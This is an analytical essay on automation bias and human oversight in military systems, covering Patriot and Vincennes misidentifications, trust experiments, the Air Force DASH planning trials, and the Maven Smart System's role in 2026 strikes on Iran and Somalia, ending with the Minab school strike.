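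British investigators found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The battery had queried the aircraft and received no answer. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have corrected itself as the Tornado changed course, but waiting was a lot to expect of people who believed a missile was about to hit their radar. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons, so an operator who sees a missile icon has little evidence that the object is really a plane.

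The Defense Science Board found three main faults. The friend-or-foe equipment worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data from other radars often did not reach the batteries, which could be "very much alone". The crews also used a largely automatic procedure, and their training taught them to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were 41,000 allied flights and nine enemy missiles.

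The Patriot batteries shot down an allied aircraft about once in every 20,000 allied flights. But they fired at only 11 targets in all, so these two mistakes made up 18% of their engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2%. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a crew therefore needs to know how many friendly aircraft are in the area, as well as how accurate the software is.

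Training had made such doubts less likely. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre ordered a separate review of the crews' performance. By the end of 2004 the Army had begun to change Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. The Defense Science Board also wanted protected corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the review, warned in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS that giving operators more nominal control would achieve little by itself. People are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right,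 and they need deep expertise to notice its mistakes.

### The Navy's way and the Army's

A 2024 study of automation bias by Kahn and colleagues for CSET compares how the two services use these systems. The technology is very similar. Both systems let an operator identify each track by hand, have the software identify it, have the software recommend targets, or allow the software to fire unless someone stops it. The main difference is what the services tell their crews to do.

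Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. The Navy has several sailors help identify an aircraft even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty. Some of the Patriot shootings happened in semi-automatic mode, in which a person has to confirm the shot. The operators confirmed targets that the software had misidentified, so requiring their confirmation did not provide a check on the software.

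The study presents the Vincennes as the opposite failure, in which people distrusted a machine that had correctly identified a civilian aircraft. The inquiry did not go that far. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and using a civilian code, which a fighter could also have used. The crew largely overlooked this data rather than overruling it.

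Relying on people does not necessarily make a ship more cautious either. Under the same Navy manual, crews were to assume that a contact was an enemy if they had little time and it had not given a correct friend-or-foe response. In both services, an unidentified aircraft was in danger if nobody found evidence to clear it, whether a person or a program had labelled it.

A second person helps only if he or she has separate evidence. Suppose a program mislabels one aircraft in 1,000, and a supervisor with a separate sensor catches nine in ten of those errors. That leaves one aircraft in 10,000 in danger. If the supervisor sees only the program's label, the figure stays close to one in 1,000. The Patriot crews had little evidence besides the program's label. The Vincennes crew had separate evidence, but the adviser repeated what a colleague had said instead of looking at it.

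Some of the remedy therefore lies in the system's design. After the inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to change the Aegis displays and to give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the friend-or-foe query follow the selected aircraft. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and the 1988 crew could not have added altitude to the captain's screen during the battle.

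### Experiments on trust

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how often people defer to a machine, which two accidents cannot show. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, who had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random.

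People with moderate experience and knowledge of AI were the most easily swayed by its advice. The chance that someone changed an answer after receiving it was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A short course on AI might therefore make an operator more easily swayed.

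The results need some caution. Changing an answer to follow correct advice is not a bias. In practice, participants got only 2.65 of five aircraft right on average, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice from any source. They also faced no danger and had no duty to protect a crew.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested.

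This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference in bias. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice against the civilians' 52%, though the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the count included every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, the advice would have matched the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

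Senior officers say they are cautious too. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers trusted a system more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left some control to people and was subject to international oversight. But the Vincennes officers might have given equally careful answers in a survey.

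None of these experiments reproduces the Patriot crews' main difficulty, a machine that is almost always right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People stay alert when a system is wrong half the time, but an operator whose system errs once in 20,000 flights may get no practice at disagreeing with it before a serious error occurs.

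### Golden Dome and decisions made in advance

Newer weapons leave crews even less time. Flight 655 was travelling at about 200 metres per second, and the Vincennes hit it seven minutes after first detecting it 87 kilometres away. A hypersonic missile flying at two kilometres per second would cover that distance in about 44 seconds. A radar could detect a high-flying missile much further away, but the crew would still have to allow time for their interceptor to reach it.

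President Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States in January 2025 and later named it Golden Dome. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. If satellites need one minute to detect it and work out its course, two minutes remain. An interceptor that averages four kilometres per second can travel 480 kilometres in that time. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, its reach falls to 360 kilometres and the area it can cover shrinks by 44%. The United States would then need nearly 80% more interceptors in orbit to cover the same area.

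Robert Work's 2016 exception for events too fast for humans to react to would allow automatic fire here. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also waived its special review for supervised weapons that protect a crewed ship or base against very fast attacks. But the waiver covers only local defence, and a network of satellites over another country's territory is hardly local.

People could still decide in advance when such a system may fire. They could switch it on only during a crisis, restrict it to launches from certain areas, and require confirmation from two kinds of sensor. The Defense Science Board's safe corridors for aircraft were a limit of this kind, as was Fogarty's proposal to treat aircraft crossing the Gulf above 25,000 feet as harmless. Crist rejected Fogarty's proposal because the international aviation authorities were already dealing with such matters. A commander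 who sets these limits well may protect more people than an operator who has 30 seconds to judge an icon on a screen.

But the limits have to suit the war being fought, and Patriot's were suited to a different kind of war. Opponents can also exploit the limits, as Iranian military aircraft sometimes did by following civilian air routes. An automatic missile shield could still kill bystanders, because China sends astronauts into orbit on large rockets from its own territory, though this seems less likely because missiles have no crew. The shield's operators would need to know about every crewed launch beforehand, and Beijing might stop announcing them in a crisis.

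Washington might switch the shield on as a precaution against a surprise attack. But a shield works best against the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike, so Russian or Chinese leaders could take the move as a sign that the United States was about to strike first.

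## The Air Force's DASH trials: planners against software

A missile's speed forces a missile-defence crew to decide in seconds, but staff who plan air strikes usually have minutes or hours. Since 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test how far software can shorten their decisions. The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them targets. The trials are part of the Air Force's contribution to CJADC2, the plan to link every sensor to every shooter.

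The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, such as whether an object is a target, and each trial in 2025 covered one of them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes the method. Battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools while programmers watched. Over two weeks, the programmers wrote software to help with that trial's decision, and the battle managers tried it in similar simulations. Everyone worked in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, which made it easy for companies and allies to join but meant that nobody could use real weapons data.

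### Three trials in 2025

The first trial, in April, was about deciding what to do about an object, such as whether to strike, rescue or resupply it. Four companies and a military team wrote software for American and Canadian battle managers. An official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that crews with software decided seven times faster on average. The software found three times as many valid solutions as people alone and made errors about as often. But the crews always worked without software first, so some of the improvement probably came from practice.

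DASH 2, held in July, focused on matching weapons to targets. This can be slow because one strike may need two aircraft with different weapons, a third to gather intelligence and a data link between them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Programs from two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Officials said the software was as accurate as people. They also said one program's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%.

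One colonel said the trial had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the trials, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the software had produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in 16 minutes, but that some of the software's options would not have worked. It might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones. Claude blamed the errors on the two-week deadline and expected that people would have to check the results for the foreseeable future.

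The two accounts are compatible. If software makes errors at the same rate as people but produces 30 times as many options, it also produces 30 times as many bad ones. A program that offers 6,000 options and is right 70% of the time gives its users 1,800 bad options, or 90 for each of the 20 problems.

The claims about speed are harder to reconcile. The general's figures imply that the software answered 120 times faster, or produced each option 400 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). The lower figure may include time that people spent using the software, but Ohlund did not say what he had measured.

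In September, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan air strikes, redirect aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protect a disabled, drifting navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software was up to 90% faster, and the best program scored 97%.

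### What the 97% measured

Henley does not explain what made a plan viable. American planning doctrine requires a course of action to be adequate, feasible, acceptable, complete and clearly different from the alternatives. If the judges in Las Vegas mainly asked whether a plan could work, they could have passed unwise plans. In RAND's wargame, sinking the Chinese submarine was viable and tactically valid, and it caused the first deaths.

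The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). If the judges knew which plans came from software, that knowledge may have influenced their marks.

The comparison also sets the best program against typical people. Suppose seven programs were equally good, each producing valid plans 80% of the time, and judges marked 30 plans from each. The luckiest of the seven would usually score close to 90%. Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points. The Air Force can reasonably focus on the winner because it can copy its best program to every headquarters, but not its best crew. It should still test the winner on new problems and compare it with the best crew as well as the typical one.

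The conditions of the test probably explain more of it. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, including tables of missiles and jammers, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best program had cleaned up all the data and converted the written briefing into a form its software could use. The 48% is therefore a poor measure of how experienced staff do their normal work. It may be a better guide to the first night of a war over Taiwan, when many staff would be tired and facing problems they had never practised.

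The trials do not yet show how much sooner American forces could hit an invasion fleet. Ohlund said none of the companies' programs was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would last a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save only 7% of that time. A faster plan strengthens deterrence by denial only if the orders, aircraft and missiles can keep up.

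A program that really is right 97% of the time creates a different problem for the people who check it. Suppose a crew reviews 100 of its plans, three of them bad. The crew catches two of the bad plans but also rejects one in ten of the good ones, so about ten of its 12 rejections are mistakes. A commander seeing that record might reasonably tell the crew to stop interfering, and the bad plans would then go through. The Patriot crews had a similar problem with software that was nearly always right.

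Trust grew even though the programs in DASH 3 were less reliable than that. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that they had increased her trust by giving her a good starting point. Using a draft this way is sensible if the user has time to find and fix the other 20%.

### Fifty hours of reading

At 30 seconds each, the 6,000 options that a program produced in one hour would take one person 50 hours to read, or 50 people the full hour. A battle manager with 20 problems in an hour has three minutes for each, enough to read six of its 300 options, so the software has to select which six to show.

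The DASH 2 programs did this by ranking their options according to the situation and the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation should achieve. They often included reasons for the ranking, which helps a person judge the top options. But a battle manager who reads six options can't know whether the fortieth was better, and rejecting all six gives them no say over the 98% they didn't see.

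People filter options too, usually without noticing. The human teams in DASH 2 came up with the three options they thought of in the time they had. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Software that suggests the satellite gives him a choice he would otherwise have missed. Integrated deterrence called for this kind of choice across the services.

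A shorter list of options can also improve decisions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports that people did better when software used an AI agent's rating of each possible action to limit what they could do next. But the benefit depends on the ratings, and in war people disagree about what makes one action better than another.

### Who sets the filter

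Suppose a program scores each strike by its percentage chance of destroying the target, minus a penalty for each expected civilian death. A nearby jet has a 90% chance of success and would kill 0.5 civilians on average. A second jet with a smaller bomb has an 80% chance and would kill 0.1. With a penalty of 20 points per death, the first jet scores 80 and the second 78. With a penalty of 30, the first scores 75 and the second 77.

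If many other options resemble the first jet, the lower penalty could push the second one off the screen. An officer who would have preferred the second jet then approves the first without knowing there was an alternative. Whoever set the penalty made the choice between them, perhaps months earlier and for every target in the campaign. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the strike tracks that person's reasons rather than the officer's.

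That person may not be a commander. The briefing in DASH 3 included the commander's intent, and the company with the best program translated it for the software. A phrase such as "limit the risk to aircrew" has no exact value, so a programmer who turns it into a number makes a military judgment. The commander could check the number only if somebody explained how it affects the list.

Ohlund's terms reflect this change. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says that a human in the loop helps to create the options. When the human is on the loop, the computer makes, sorts, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". By the usual definition, the person in the second arrangement is still "in the loop" and the human role is unchanged, even though the person has lost most of the work of deciding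 what to consider.

Setting a filter can be real control, like setting the limits of an air-defence system in advance. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use decision-support systems. Commanders could also choose the weights themselves and see how changing the weights affects the list.

The list should also contain substantially different options, because six versions of the same air strike give a person very little choice. This is still a technical problem. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) demonstrates planning software for ground battles but leaves open how best to group the results for a decision-maker.

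Staff could also inspect the options the filter rejects. Reading 50 randomly chosen ones would take 25 minutes. If 3% of the rejected options were better than those on the screen, the sample would have a 78% chance of including at least one better option. Staff couldn't do this for every target during a battle, but they could do it after each exercise.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of buying the Air Force's command software, favoured keeping each program's task narrow. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports his reason, which was that people would still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like. This works for an experienced officer with a familiar problem, but less well when a battle manager trained in air operations has to judge a plan that includes a cyberattack and a satellite. The software seems to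 be most useful for plans of that kind.

### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger trial called MASH. In the sequence Henley describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one program recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons for each recommendation, and a third added supporting forces. If the first program leaves out "keep watching", the other two never evaluate it, and the person at the end sees a list of strikes that looks complete. Ohlund wanted computers to evaluate every possible combination and give the right commander "the highest quality menu of decisions".

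Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the software. That is about ten minutes per task, far more than a Patriot crew had. But the team used the time it saved to handle more tasks rather than to check each one for longer.

In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was continuing and that the first trends resembled earlier results. He did not say how many plans were valid. The Air Force does not appear to have published a full analysis of any trial, and most of its figures come from press releases and interviews soon after each event.

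A further two-week trial followed in July, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation. Changing the rules was a useful addition, because a filter suited to the old ones may put forbidden strikes at the top of the list or hide strikes that have become lawful. The article gives no results for speed or validity.

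Ohlund said the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Judges will find it harder to score solutions to these problems as valid or invalid. Two sound plans may differ mainly in how much they endanger aircrew and civilians, and the software will rank them by weights that someone has chosen.

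## The Maven Smart System: AI-assisted targeting from Somalia to Iran

None of the DASH programs was ready for war, but the Pentagon already had a system that did similar work. By September 2026, every American combatant command was using the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The system merges intelligence, helps staff find targets and suggests weapons to hit them. US forces relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

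Project Maven began in 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, put a Marine colonel named Drew Cukor in charge of bringing AI into military operations. The team started with drone video, because the armed forces were recording far more of it than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, the interface where users see and act on what the algorithms have found. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has about 80,000 users. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget.

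### How a target passes through Maven

Suppose a satellite photographs the missile truck from the earlier kill-chain example. An image-recognition program draws a yellow box around the truck, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. Maven places the truck on a map that also shows radar returns, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.

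If a user selects the truck as a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one and sends a strike request up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, the same screen shows the damage.

A planned campaign involves more people than this sequence suggests. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the stages, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. The commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A "weaponeer" matches munitions to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for each unit.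 Maven can shorten several of these stages, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

Image recognition can find objects, but people have to judge who is inside them. In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge during the raid whether it was a threat.

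### What Claude added

Palantir agreed in November 2024 to bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, onto the military's classified networks. Users could then question Maven in ordinary English and have it summarise reports or look for patterns in thousands of detections. In CBS News's *How the military is using AI in war*, a person familiar with Claude's military uses said it was mainly used to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports. Defense One calls Claude an add-on, because Maven was already merging data and assessing damage without it, and says Claude does not recommend targets directly.

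The Washington Post gave Claude a larger role. According to Responsible Statecraft's account of the Post's story, Maven "powered by Claude" proposed hundreds of targets before the war, ranked them and supplied their coordinates. This describes the combined system, so it does not show which part did each task. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a model can influence the choice of target without recommending anything, for example by omitting a sentence about a building's new occupants when it summarises a ten-page report.

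Anthropic's terms required people to make the targeting decisions, and Claude did not approve strikes or fire weapons. The Pentagon ordered Claude removed just as the war began, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use, but kept using it in Iran while looking for a replacement.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most widely quoted evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an army headquarters that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers and programmers developed the system together in 90-day cycles. Using Maven, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

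The comparison is between an exercise and a war. Scarlet Dragon began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, which do not hide and have no civilians nearby. Probasco left out operational details because the system was in use, so the comparison does not include error rates. The 20 people also had help from at least 21 companies that worked on the software, some of which sent engineers to sit beside the soldiers. It is unclear whether the figure of 2,000 includes similar support.

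The result suggests that Maven saved a lot of labour in passing information between offices. It does not mean that 20 people could run a war, although Tech Brew applied the figure to Iran, where it said AI "apparently" had the same effect.

Army leaders hoped eventually to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20, deciding alone, would have 72 seconds per decision. Soldiers in the exercises sometimes overruled the software, and they switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. But a drop in accuracy is easier to notice on a firing range than in combat, because the organisers of an exercise know what is really there.

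### The pace in Iran

Defense One (2026) took its figure of more than 1,000 targets on the first day from military fact sheets and statements. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* gives the two-day total from Central Command (CENTCOM), and successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) give later totals. Most of the totals are minimums, so the daily averages are rough.

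| Period | Targets struck by the end of it | Average per day | Source of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | Defense One |
| Day 2 | More than 1,250 | 250 | WDEF |
| Days 3–13 | About 6,000 | 430 | CENTCOM |
| Days 14–29 | More than 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| Days 30–38 | More than 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

News reports often call the total 13,000 strikes, but Central Command counted targets, and one target may take several bombs.

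A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had split the targets and worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. That is enough time to look at recent pictures and ask a colleague about them, but probably not to resolve a serious doubt.

However, staff could have reviewed at least some of the first day's targets earlier. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against this set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. If the same 20 teams had spent 60 eight-hour days on 1,000 targets, they would have had more than nine hours for each. Staff were more likely to rush their review of targets they found after the war began. At 430 targets a day, 20 teams working around the clock would have 67 minutes for each.

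Target files prepared long in advance can be out of date by the time of a strike. The strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the campaign, which killed more than 170 people, apparently relied on old intelligence.

It is also hard to tell how much of the pace was due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both are right, American forces in that phase struck several times as many targets a day as CSIS's comparison implies was possible before Maven. The number of targets a force can hit also depends on its aircraft and missiles, and on how many worthwhile targets the enemy has. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim from Katrina Manson's book *Project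 Maven* that the programme has raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a day. The busiest day for which Central Command gave a figure reached about a fifth of that, so software was probably not the main limit.

The Pentagon has published more about how heavily staff used Maven than about what they gained from it. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use rose by 89% during the campaign and that users used about 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) in a single day. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this work produced.

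### Were the delays waste or checking?

Cukor said that before such software, his analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By his figures, a ten-hour case included only 18 minutes of analysis. Software that gathered the data instantly could cut the case to 18 minutes without reducing the analysis. It could also let the analysts spend the full ten hours on analysis, if their commanders preferred better answers to more targets.

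Much of the old work was waste. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Each transfer took time and risked a mistyped coordinate.

Other delays can be useful. An analyst who has to ask another agency for a picture may find that it is newer than the map and shows a different building. A delay serves as a check only if it brings in separate evidence, which the Patriot crews mostly lacked. Working from one shared map may save hours, but an error in it can mislead everyone who uses it.

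CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is possible, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. Defense One, however, argues that in the Iran campaign Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate each step. Its evidence is the failure to check the school's entry against newer data. That failure is consistent with the argument, but staff also make such mistakes when they have plenty of time. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

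To settle the question, investigators would need a log of how long reviewers spent on each target, what material they opened, and how often they rejected a target. A rejection rate near zero would suggest either that the proposed targets were very good or that reviewers did very little checking, and an audit of a random sample could show which. The Pentagon has not published such figures for Iran.

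### Somalia before and after Maven

Officials argue that AI also makes strikes more precise. Stanley told a conference in May 2026 that people and machines checking each other would "drastically reduce the errors". Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, looked for such an effect in Somalia, one of the first places where American forces used Maven.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses December 2017 as its starting point because Manson's book dates Maven's arrival at a Somali airbase to that month. Airwars compares its records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about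 one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike to 0.52.

The change from one in seven to one in five is weak evidence that the risk per strike rose. The counts are roughly 9 harmful strikes out of 64, then 32 out of 153. If the risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

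The rules for strikes also changed. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain a rise in strikes and deaths even if software played no part. Nine months of the "before" period fell after the designation, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

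The counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths in the campaign since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents that the United States has confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair. The range rises to 244 to 407 if every local allegation is included, while the US military acknowledges five deaths.

Airwars cannot separate the effect of AI from other factors because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. The analysis therefore does not show that Maven increased civilian deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it does. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This is a fair reading, although deaths might have risen even more without Maven. A better test would compare strikes planned with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules.

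The technology was also poor at the time. According to Manson, the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Today's models are much better, so Somalia in 2018 is a weak guide to Iran in 2026.

The United States has carried out at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026, but its Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm last year, as DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Without those figures, it will be harder to tell whether Maven has made strikes there more precise.

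### Options that nobody asked for

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which does more than answer users' questions. According to ExecutiveGov, its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. People keep authority over targeting decisions. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports concerns about how the Pentagon will govern such software.

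With an older decision-support tool, a commander usually first decides what needs attention. Agents that search continuously can take over part of that choice. They might detect a missile launcher that no analyst was looking for, but they could also take up commanders' time with targets that are lawful and easy to find but make little difference to the war.

The promised seconds cover the time from a discovery to an option, and people still need time to judge that option. If the agents produced an option every ten seconds, twenty teams spending 29 minutes per option could review only 11% of them. Software would have to filter out the rest, as in the DASH trials.

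It is not yet clear how well Agent Network works. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, and had said nothing about their progress by mid-August. They also criticise a rule requiring the department to adopt new leading models within 30 days of release. The rule leaves little time to test a model before staff rely on it, and staff may have to learn a new model's faults just as they have got used to the old one's.

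### Did the speed deter anyone?

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and "the avoidance of wars". The war with Iran is a poor test of this claim, because the United States and Israel started it and there was no Iranian attack that day for Maven to deter.

Iran retaliated against the campaign despite losing more than 1,000 targets in a day, and the Pentagon said in the first days that it had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. The bombing did not end the attacks for good either. On 18 November Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported an Iranian claim to have struck an American base in Kuwait for the first time in nearly three months.

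Fast targeting may still have limited the damage. One of the Washington Post's sources said that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. If so, they did it by helping to destroy weapons, which does not depend on what Iranian leaders think. Deterrence would mean that Iran chose not to fire missiles it still had because it feared the response. Iran may have held some back for that reason, but the public evidence does not show it.

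The effect on other countries could be larger. Epic Fury gave China a public demonstration of software that is normally hard to observe. But the demonstration was against a weaker opponent whose targets, many of them buildings, American forces had studied for years. An invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would move, jam the sensors and shoot back with much better air defences. Chinese planners might conclude that an invasion is less likely to succeed, or equally that they should attack Maven's data links and satellites first.

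Joshi argues that the campaign had "operational excellence" but no mechanism linking its targets to the aims of the war. This also matters for deterrence, because other governments can learn little from a long list of destroyed targets about what would make the United States attack or stop.

Fast targeting could also make a first strike more tempting, as Altmann and Sauer feared swarms would. A government that expects such a strike has more reason to let junior commanders fire its missiles. No public evidence shows that Maven influenced the decision to attack Iran.

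## The Minab school strike: what human approval did not catch

On the first morning of Operation Epic Fury, 28 February 2026, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American target files still described it as military. As far as anyone outside the Pentagon can tell, people approved the target in the usual way and none of them caught the mistake.

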